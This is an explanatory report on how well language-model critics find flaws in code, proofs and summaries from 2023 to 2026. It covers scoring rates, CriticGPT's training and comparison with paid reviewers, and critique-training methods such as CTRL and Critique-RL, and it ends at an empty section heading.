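# How well language-model critics find flaws in model outputs, 2023 to 2026

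## What does a model critic do, and how is it scored?

A language-model critic is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is asked or trained to point out flaws in a piece of work. The work is usually another model's output, such as a program, a chain of reasoning, a mathematical proof, or a summary of a document. The critic receives the original question and the answer, and returns a list of alleged flaws, a verdict on whether the answer is acceptable, or both.

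People build critics because models now produce work faster than people can check it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 software developers showing that the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A common response is to have a second model review every change before it joins the shared code. Proofs are even harder to check because only an expert can referee them. How much a critic helps depends on how many flaws it misses and how much time its readers lose to false reports.

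### Where the task comes from

The present form of the task goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to write critiques. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and the researchers worried that raters would reward flaws they could not see. A critic that points out those flaws might keep the ratings accurate on work too hard for people to judge alone.

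The team tested critiques on summarisation, where a model read a story or an article and summarised one aspect of it, such as the setting. Human labellers wrote demonstrations of several tasks, and the team fine-tuned a single model on all of them. The model learned to write summaries, answer yes or no to whether a summary had flaws, critique it, and judge whether a given critique was valid and helpful. In one sample, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

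To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked labellers to list faults in summaries, with or without eight model-written critiques. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, giving each a flaw that was hard to spot and recording what it was. Unaided labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and labellers with critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the labellers' complaints were valid. They accepted 73% of the unaided complaints and 71% of the assisted ones, so labellers with critiques found more flaws without a noticeable rise in invalid complaints. These figures are for a person working with a critic, and a critic working alone can do better or worse.

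In that set-up, the model had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, and its separate yes-or-no judgement decided whether to ask for one. Without that step, a critic of this kind objects to every sound answer. On summaries, the yes-or-no score was a better guide than the written critiques to which of two answers was good, and larger models did not close the gap. The critiques did better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into their critiques.

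A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs and had experts mark where each one failed. They scored critics on the verdict alone, and again on whether their stated reasons also matched the experts' analysis. Under the stricter rule, the share of invalid proofs that critics correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Scores based on verdicts alone therefore overstate how useful a critic is to people who mean to act on its written findings.

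### Four outcomes and three rates

Every item that a critic reviews ends in one of four ways.

| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is flawed** | catch | miss |
| **Item is sound** | false alarm | correct pass |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports: catches / (catches + misses).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items in which the critic reports a flaw: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes).
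- Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are real: catches / (catches + false alarms).

These formulas are enough when a critic gives one verdict per item, but a critic that returns a list of flaws has to be scored flaw by flaw. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method, which compares the set of real errors in each proof with the set of reported errors. Recall is the number of errors in both sets, summed over all proofs, divided by the total number of real errors. Precision is the same sum divided by the total number of reported errors. Scoring by item and scoring by flaw can give very different results. Suppose a program has three bugs, and the critic names one of them and invents another. Scoring by item counts this as a catch, while scoring by flaw gives a recall of one in three and a precision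 of one in two.

A critic may raise a hallucinated flaw, which does not exist in the output, or a nitpick, which is true but too minor to matter. Whoever runs the test decides which flaws are minor. Shen and colleagues told their code reviewer to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to offer remarks on style as feedback. The experts in Kong and colleagues' study separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. Whether a critic is scored as right for objecting to a slip of notation can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

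The terms for these outcomes can mislead readers who compare papers, because "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. In code review, a positive is a reported bug, so *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on bug detection, uses "false positive" for clean code that a model flags. In proof checking, a positive is often a valid proof. *AdvancedMathBench* defines it this way, so its false positives are wrong proofs that the critic accepted. Other proof-checking papers treat an error as the positive case. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, uses "false positive" for the rejection of a sound proof, and Barkallah and colleagues also take "contains error" as the positive case.

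Other authors use their own terms. Shen and colleagues call a miss a "false success", and the "accepted-error rate" in *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) also counts misses. The "known-defect detection rate" in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code-review systems, is a recall. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), another such test, uses the abbreviation FPR, normally "false-positive rate", for a hallucination rate for review comments, which is closer to a measure of precision. This report uses "miss" for a flawed item that gets through and "false alarm" for a complaint about a sound item, whatever the source called them.

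### The share of flawed items

Recall depends only on the flawed items, and the false-alarm rate only on the sound ones. Precision depends on both, so it changes with the proportion of flawed items even if the critic stays the same.

Take a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and give it 1,000 programs to review.

| | 500 of 1,000 flawed | 50 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 400 | 40 |
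| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Correct passes | 450 | 855 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |
| Sound share of what passes | 450/550 = 82% | 855/865 = 99% |

In the first batch a programmer who follows up a complaint nearly always finds a bug. In the second, seven complaints in ten lead nowhere. If p is the share of flawed items, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

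precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

This critic's precision falls to one half when one program in nine is flawed, and falls further as flaws become rarer. To keep precision at 89% in the second batch, the critic could raise only five false alarms among the 950 sound programs, a rate of about 0.5%. These calculations assume that recall stays the same, which may be optimistic because the flaws left in careful work are probably subtle.

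Tests of critics tend to include many flawed items because recall is hard to measure with only a few. This can make precision much higher on the test than it would be where flaws are rarer. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. At its high-effort setting, the model rejected 30 of the wrong changes and 2 of the correct ones, for a precision of 94%. But only about 16.7% of changes are wrong in the larger pool from which the sample came, and at that share the same error rates would give a precision of about 66%.

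The flaw rate also affects how many of the changes the reviewer accepts are correct. When 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, 91.2% of the accepted ones are correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer. If half the incoming changes were wrong, only 67.5% of the accepted ones would be correct. A team therefore needs a rough idea of its own flaw rate to learn much from a published score.

A critic can have high accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, even when everything it approves is wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted 7, so its accuracy was 85%. Some researchers prefer balanced scores for this reason. Shen and colleagues, for instance, average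 the share of wrong changes rejected and the share of correct ones accepted, so that both groups count equally whatever their sizes. The average still treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few users would.

Developers can also reduce missed flaws by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Barkallah and colleagues run a critic several times on the same proof and accept the proof only if every run accepts it. Extra runs can add reported errors but never remove any, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall. If two runs of the example critic erred independently, they would catch 96% of flawed programs and raise false alarms on 19% of sound ones. But runs of one model do not err independently. On a set of research-level proofs, repeating a plain prompt to GPT-5.5 barely raised recall. A recall figure means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate or precision,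 because a critic that flags every output has perfect recall.

### Inserted and natural flaws

Calculating these rates requires knowing which items are flawed, and one way to know is to insert the flaws deliberately. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each kind of error matched a deduction in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems, so they could control the type and severity of the errors. The traps that misled labellers in the summarisation study were also inserted deliberately.

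When people insert flaws into a model's output, they know how many there are to find, so they can measure a critic's recall. But inserted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models make unprompted, because a person trying to fool a reviewer makes different errors from a model that has misread the question. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. It reports that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural bugs that raters had already noticed.

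Natural flaws avoid that doubt, but a test can include only those that somebody has already found. Barkallah and colleagues gathered 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction, with 109 known errors among them. Recall on this collection measures how well a critic finds the kinds of errors that people eventually notice, not those that stay hidden. The Django changes have a similar limit. They were ordinary agent-written code that had passed the project's usual tests, and stronger tests written later exposed most of the wrong ones. Code with bugs that the stronger tests also missed counts as correct unless a reader spots them.

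### When the reference label is wrong

An incomplete list of known flaws also makes a critic's precision look lower than it is. If a critic reports a real error that the test's builders overlooked, the scoring rule counts it as a hallucinated flaw because it matches nothing on the reference list. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their collection of corrected papers. The papers' authors disclosed some errors but may not have disclosed others, so the count of false reports is an upper bound and the measured precision is a lower bound.

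Missing labels lower measured precision most for good critics. A better critic that catches 40 of the 50 flawed programs in the earlier batch and raises 10 false alarms has a true precision of 80%. If the labels omit 10 of the 50 flaws, including 8 that the critic caught, only 32 of its 50 reports count as correct, and its measured precision falls to 64%. The weaker critic from the earlier example would drop only from 30% to 24%. As critics improve, a growing share of their apparent false alarms may be real flaws that the labels omit.

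Such faults are common enough to change results. After collecting their reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight "wrong" changes became correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail that the original request never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Three "correct" changes became wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handled. The relabelling reduced false alarms by Opus 5.5 at high effort from 5 of 30 correct changes to 2 of 35, and its miss rate from 55% to 45%. Some of the new labels may still be mistaken. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong after the recheck, a model later judged that the request did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked.

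Rechecking only the cases where the critic disagrees with the label introduces bias, because every correction must favour the critic. The researchers therefore rechecked all 90 labels. Reference texts in formal mathematics can also contain errors. AI audits for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already reviewed.

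Disagreement among experts also limits how reliably critics can be scored. Two annotators graded the damaged olympiad proofs of Ospanov and colleagues on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Matching a critic's free-text complaint to a known error also takes judgement, so many studies use another language model for this. Kong and colleagues checked their grading model against experts and found 96.7% agreement. Without such a check, a difference of a few points between two critics may come from the grading model.

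### Critics and proofs about the world

These measurements are relevant to a proposal for making powerful AI systems safe by proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

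The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Suppose the world model for a self-driving car leaves out pedestrians who step into the road between parked vans. The verifier may correctly prove that the car never hits anyone in the model, but the real car could still hit someone. A specification that omits cyclists creates the same problem. The proof checker cannot detect either error because it takes the world model and the specification as given.

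It is sometimes possible to calculate how much errors in a world model weaken a guarantee. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. Someone still has to determine ε, which again raises the question of how to check the model.

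Hand-written world models already exist for aircraft controllers and similar systems, but the paper expresses doubt that people can write sufficiently accurate ones for something like an economy or an ecosystem. It suggests, among other options, having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is human-readable code that describes uncertain events. It lists predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would bring. Level 2 is a machine-learned model that people test by checking whether it assigns enough credence to accepted scientific models. Level 3 covers causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped to generate them. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.

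The paper proposes that AI systems help check specifications. They could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates conflict, so that people can see how the choice matters. The paper also calls for monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to bring the system to a safe state, though this helps only if the signs appear before the harm.

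A critic in this role would work under the hardest conditions described above. The flaws would be natural, nobody would know in advance how common they were, and there would be no answer key. The two kinds of error would also do unequal harm. A false alarm would take up an expert's afternoon, while a missed flaw would become a premise of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues don't estimate how often an AI critic would make either mistake.

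## Can a model be trained to find bugs that paid reviewers miss?

OpenAI showed in June 2024 that a model can be trained to find bugs that paid reviewers miss, at least in short programs. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that comments on ChatGPT's code. It found more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the same code, but it also made more false complaints. Since 2025 several groups have instead trained critics by rewarding them when their comments lead the model they are critiquing to a correct answer.

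### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, and a separate reward model is trained to predict which answers they prefer. OpenAI then trains ChatGPT further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who compare the answers, and trained it in nearly the same way.

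The raw material was questions and answers from ChatGPT's own training data. The team kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. For most of the data, the procedure had five steps:

1. A contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
2. Critic models wrote several critiques of the altered code. A critique quotes passages of the code and attaches a comment to each.
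3. The same contractor compared three of these critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic so that its critiques scored higher with the reward model.

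In one example, the original Python function made a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to make n references to a single list, so that adding an item to one would add it to all. The new code is shorter and runs without an error message.

The contractors also had to make the bugs hard for models to find. They could query a critic as they worked, and OpenAI told them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team replaced the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection. As a result, ChatGPT had missed many of the bugs, and an early CriticGPT had missed many others.

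### Why inserted bugs made better training data

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons not to take the cheaper route of skipping the first step and having contractors rate critiques of ordinary answers. Many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, so critiques of them teach the critic little. When an answer does have one, the contractor may not know about it and so can't tell when a critique misses it. Contractors may also be unable to check an obscure complaint, in which case their preferences depend partly on style.

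An inserted bug gives the contractor something definite to look for. Two contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a bug description to refer to. The team suspects that inserted bugs helped because more consistent ratings produce a better reward model. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, but GPT-4 scored that comparison instead of human raters, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

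CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, the version that used only reinforcement learning could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, although it made fewer false claims. Part of the gap may exist because the production version of ChatGPT was trained with more data and computation. When the team trained a version of ChatGPT with amounts closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall on natural bugs.

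McAleese and colleagues suggested that models might insert more realistic bugs than people do. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a system in which one agent inserts bugs into software projects and a second agent, the solver, tries to repair them. The first agent's reward depends on automatic checks of each bug's quality and on how hard the bug is for the solver to repair. The system also reuses the broken code from the solver's failed repairs as new bugs, much as developers introduce errors while trying to fix something else. The solver learns to repair code, not to criticise it, so the paper does not test whether such bugs would train a better critic.

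### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. To control this trade-off, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews a program and needs no further training.

In the first round, the critic writes four candidate critiques. The procedure constrains the sampling so that each candidate has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. The best two go forward. In each of the next three rounds, the critic extends both survivors in four different ways, again with a new quotation, and the best two of those go forward. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure then picks the one with the highest value of

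reward-model score + b × number of highlighted passages,

where b is a bonus that the user sets.

Suppose one candidate critique highlights two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another highlights five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of b = 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With b = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. A larger bonus therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. The reward model limits the false claims, because it should give a low score to a critique padded with weak complaints.

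McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length during the search. Most of the published results use the third, which produced four highlighted passages on average. They do not know which balance is best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would require collecting data separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

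### How it compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, and they declined 4% of the tasks. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own work.

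One test set contained inserted bugs held out from training, and the other contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The first set was hard for models because contractors had designed the bugs to get past a critic, although it resembled CriticGPT's training data. The second set gave people an advantage because a person had already found every bug in it.

On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ChatGPT with a prompt caught many more than the contractors did, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The margin was smaller on natural bugs:

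| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human contractors' critiques about 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's critiques about as often. The paper's abstract gives the first result, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the second. The similar results suggest that raters found ChatGPT's critiques about as good as the contractors'.

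These preferences are weaker evidence than the count of inserted bugs, because a critique can be preferred for being longer or better written, while the count depends on whether it mentioned a specific error. McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques to see why they found fewer bugs. The most important reason was that the contractors made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, so the result applies to a typical paid reviewer rather than the best available one.

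Training the models as critics made a large difference. The team trained critics of several sizes and compared each with an ordinary ChatGPT-style model of the same size. They roughly extrapolated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs through size alone.

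OpenAI's earlier work on summaries found that models could sometimes recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues revisited this question for code in another experiment, training classifiers to judge whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so written critiques often revealed errors in code that the classifier missed.

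### False complaints and human-critic teams

CriticGPT made fewer false complaints than ChatGPT but many more than the contractors. The order was the same whether hallucinated flaws were counted alone or together with nitpicks.

One of the published samples contains both a useful comment and some poor ones. A user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get round this with a directory called "/safedir2". It also warned of vulnerabilities and objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else. A programmer who understands the first comment would probably dismiss the objection about reading, but a less experienced one might spend time on both.

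To test whether people could filter out the bad comments, the researchers pre-filled the contractors' review forms with CriticGPT's critique and let them edit it. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote comments or added their own. Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone. They made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

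The teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted contractors slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's, though the intervals overlapped. The people in the teams helped by removing false claims. A smaller length bonus would also have reduced CriticGPT's false claims, but it would then have missed more bugs. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false claims than the model alone did at any setting. However, according to the announcement, trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading a hallucinated flaw.

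### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not code, so they fell outside the material CriticGPT had trained on. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly.

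The two groups of answers were selected differently, so these figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding flaws. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the 6% to "flawless" answers without that filter. Some of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, and some from the critique helping the reviewer see what was wrong. Reviewers may also have accepted a few false complaints.

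The overall gain depends on how often the critic complained. If it complained about a quarter of the answers, reviewers would have found substantial problems in 6% of all answers (24% of that quarter), the same as an ordinary second rating but with a quarter of the reviewing. If it complained about nearly all of them, reviewers would have found about four times as many bad answers as a second rating, with about the same amount of reviewing. In either case, about three in four complaints did not lead to a substantial problem. Reviewing the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first improved the hit rate and reduced the share of hallucinated flaws.

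### Where the critic did not help

CriticGPT's successes were on short pieces of code. The answers in its training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a few dozen lines of code, and no task involved several files. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are hard to point to in a single comment. They describe the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated flaws as "still quite high" despite the improvement over ChatGPT.

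In an experiment on competition programming, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to a hard problem. The contractors saw one solution that had passed its tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. The researchers suspect the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce any correct solution to these problems, while the critic had one attempt at each critique and no search procedure. This experiment is closer than the others to the case where oversight matters most, when the work is at the limit of what the author model can do.

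OpenAI wanted critics to improve ChatGPT by improving the ratings used to train it, but the team did not test this by training one chatbot with critic-assisted ratings and another without them. If a critic repeatedly makes the same mistake and raters accept it, the ratings become consistently biased, and the chatbot may learn that bias. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was beginning to add critics to its rating process. It has since trained a code reviewer that can search an entire project and run the code, and reports that these abilities improve the reviewer's recall and precision.

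### Rewarding critiques that lead to a repair

CriticGPT needed months of paid human ratings. Tests can replace the raters when the goal is to measure whether a critique helped the author model. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CTRL that uses tests for this purpose. An author model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the author model revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic does not see the tests when it reviews new work.

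Training has two stages. In the first, the critic writes critiques with hints based on test results, such as the exact error message. The researchers then remove the hints and train the critic to produce the same critiques without them. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 18,800 programming problems. For each program the critic writes a group of critiques, and the author model makes a revision from each. The training signal for a critique is

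A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If two critiques out of eight lead to a passing program, each of the two gets a signal of about +1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from that program.

The critic and the author model both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The results below show, as percentages of all problems, the effect of one round of criticism and revision on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

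| Critic | Passing programs | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o led to slightly more repairs than the fully trained CTRL critic, but CTRL did better overall because it broke fewer programs that already worked. About one correct program in nine still became wrong after CTRL's review (0.85% of all programs, when 7.88% were correct at first). With the critic from the first stage of training, nearly four in ten did.

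An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.76%. Training therefore helped the critic about as much as seeing the test results would have. Even so, only about 5% of the wrong programs became correct after one round.

Further rounds helped, and the pass rate reached 16.24% after five. Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two probabilities: c, that a correct program stays correct, and w, that a wrong one becomes correct. If p is the current share of correct programs, the share after the next round is

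p·c + (1 − p)·w.

The first-round results imply c ≈ 0.89 and w ≈ 0.05. If these stayed constant, about 22% of the programs would pass after five rounds. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the easier repairs come first. With constant probabilities, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at w / (1 − c + w), so a critic that often breaks correct programs limits the benefit of further rounds, even if it also leads to many repairs. For example, on MBPP+, a set of simpler problems, 77.83% of programs passed at the start and 76.03% passed after five rounds of criticism from the untrained critic.

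The trained critic also helped when a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the programs. The CodeContests pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. When GPT-4o criticised its own programs, five rounds left the rate unchanged. But the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained Qwen critic did on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems. A single round raised the pass rate from 32.32% to 33.39% with the trained critic and to 35.36% with the untrained one.

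When Qwen2.5-Coder revised its LiveCodeBench programs with the trained critic's advice, 16.61% of them ran out of time, up from 10.54% without a critic. The trained critic recommended larger changes than an untrained one did, and some of the rewritten programs were slower.

### A useful critique can still contain a wrong verdict

This kind of reward measures whether a critique helped a particular author model, not whether the critique was true. A vague or mistaken comment earns the full reward if the author model happens to get the program right on its second attempt, while an accurate comment earns nothing if the author model cannot fix the bug.

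In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on school mathematics problems with known answers and compared how three rewards affected the critics' judgement. The first reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, and the second on the change in correctness from the original answer to the revision. The third gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct, and nothing when the revision was wrong.

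The first two rewards made critics too cautious. They learned to protect correct answers but were poor at getting wrong ones fixed. The two rewards differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critic cannot influence, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. The third reward made critics too aggressive. They prompted more repairs but also persuaded the author model to abandon correct answers. Under that reward, a critic loses 0.2 points when a correct answer becomes wrong and gains 1 when a wrong answer is fixed, so objecting raises its expected reward even when it thinks the answer is probably right. Each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

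To address this, Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages, starting with its verdicts. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only for correctly saying whether the original answer is right. In stage two, it also earns a reward when the revision is correct, but it still gets a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one model. They compared this method with CTRL's reward on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as both author and critic.

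| Critic's training | Final answers correct | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.74% | – |
| Imitation of example critiques only | 51.84% | 67.59% |
| CTRL's reward | 53.86% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 58.40% | 85.20% |

A critic that called every original answer wrong would give the right verdict about 54% of the time. CTRL's reward was well above that level but left much room for improvement. Better verdicts also appear to have made the advice more useful. When the researchers told the critics in advance which answers were wrong, so that only the quality of the advice mattered, the two-stage critic still did best.

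Gains varied between subjects. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the two-stage critic raised accuracy only from 63.39% to 65.75%, and the critic trained by imitation lowered it to 59.45%. On TheoremQA, whose questions were unlike those in training, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%.

*ProCrit* (2026) combines the same two rewards for detecting sarcasm in posts that contain an image and text. The critic earns one reward for scoring drafts accurately and another when its feedback leads a fixed author model to a better answer. Feedback that produces no visible improvement counts as neutral, to discourage generic advice on every draft.

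### Training the critic and the author together

A critic trained on the programs of one version of an author model may be out of date once the author model improves, because the newer version makes different mistakes. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the critic and the author model on the same programs. The author model writes eight programs for each problem, and the system tests them all. The critic learns to predict which will pass, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing import.

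The critic's scores then influence the author's training, but only to the extent that they agree with the tests. The training signal for program i is

Aᵢ + α·ρ·Sᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the usual signal from the test results, Sᵢ is the critic's score relative to the others in the group, and α is a constant, set to 0.5. The factor ρ is the correlation between the critic's ranking of the eight programs and the test results. A critic that ranks them well has a strong influence. If its ranking is unrelated to the results, ρ is near zero and the author learns from the tests alone.

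With Qwen3-8B, another small open model, the average pass rate on six programming benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for training on test results without a critic. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, the rate rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. The system also needed only 10.7 test runs per solved problem instead of 18.6, because it tested only the candidates the critic ranked highest.

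Most of this benefit came from changing the author model. Cao and He tested a trained critic that only chose among programs from an author model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The average pass rate across six benchmarks was 42.5%, compared with 41.2% for a prompted reviewer without special training. The pass rates are also weak evidence of how many bugs the critic missed or invented, because a critic can improve an author model's training by ranking programs roughly in the right order even if many of its written comments are wrong.

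### Work without an answer key

All these methods need a way to confirm that the revised work is correct. Tests can do this for programs, and known answers for mathematics problems, but neither exists for essays or for checking whether a formal model has left out something important.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three substitutes, all of which use a language model as a judge. In the first, the judge scores the critique alone on six criteria, including whether it is specific, faithful and important. In the second, the judge compares only the revision with the original, giving 1 point if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. In the third, the judge uses the original, the critique and the revision to assess whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the author model acted on it, and whether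 that part of the work improved.

The third reward fixes a problem with the test-based methods, since a critic should no longer earn full credit when the author model improves its work for reasons unrelated to the criticism. But the judge has to decide for itself whether the weakness was real. If it makes the same mistakes as the critic, it can reward a false criticism and give no credit for a correct one.

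## How reliable is AI review of code in working projects?

Published figures for AI code review vary widely. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured a precision of 3.56% for another review agent. Most of this gap arises because the two figures count different things. Recall varies less. In most tests, the better reviewers found between a quarter and a half of the known flaws.

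### How current reviewers work

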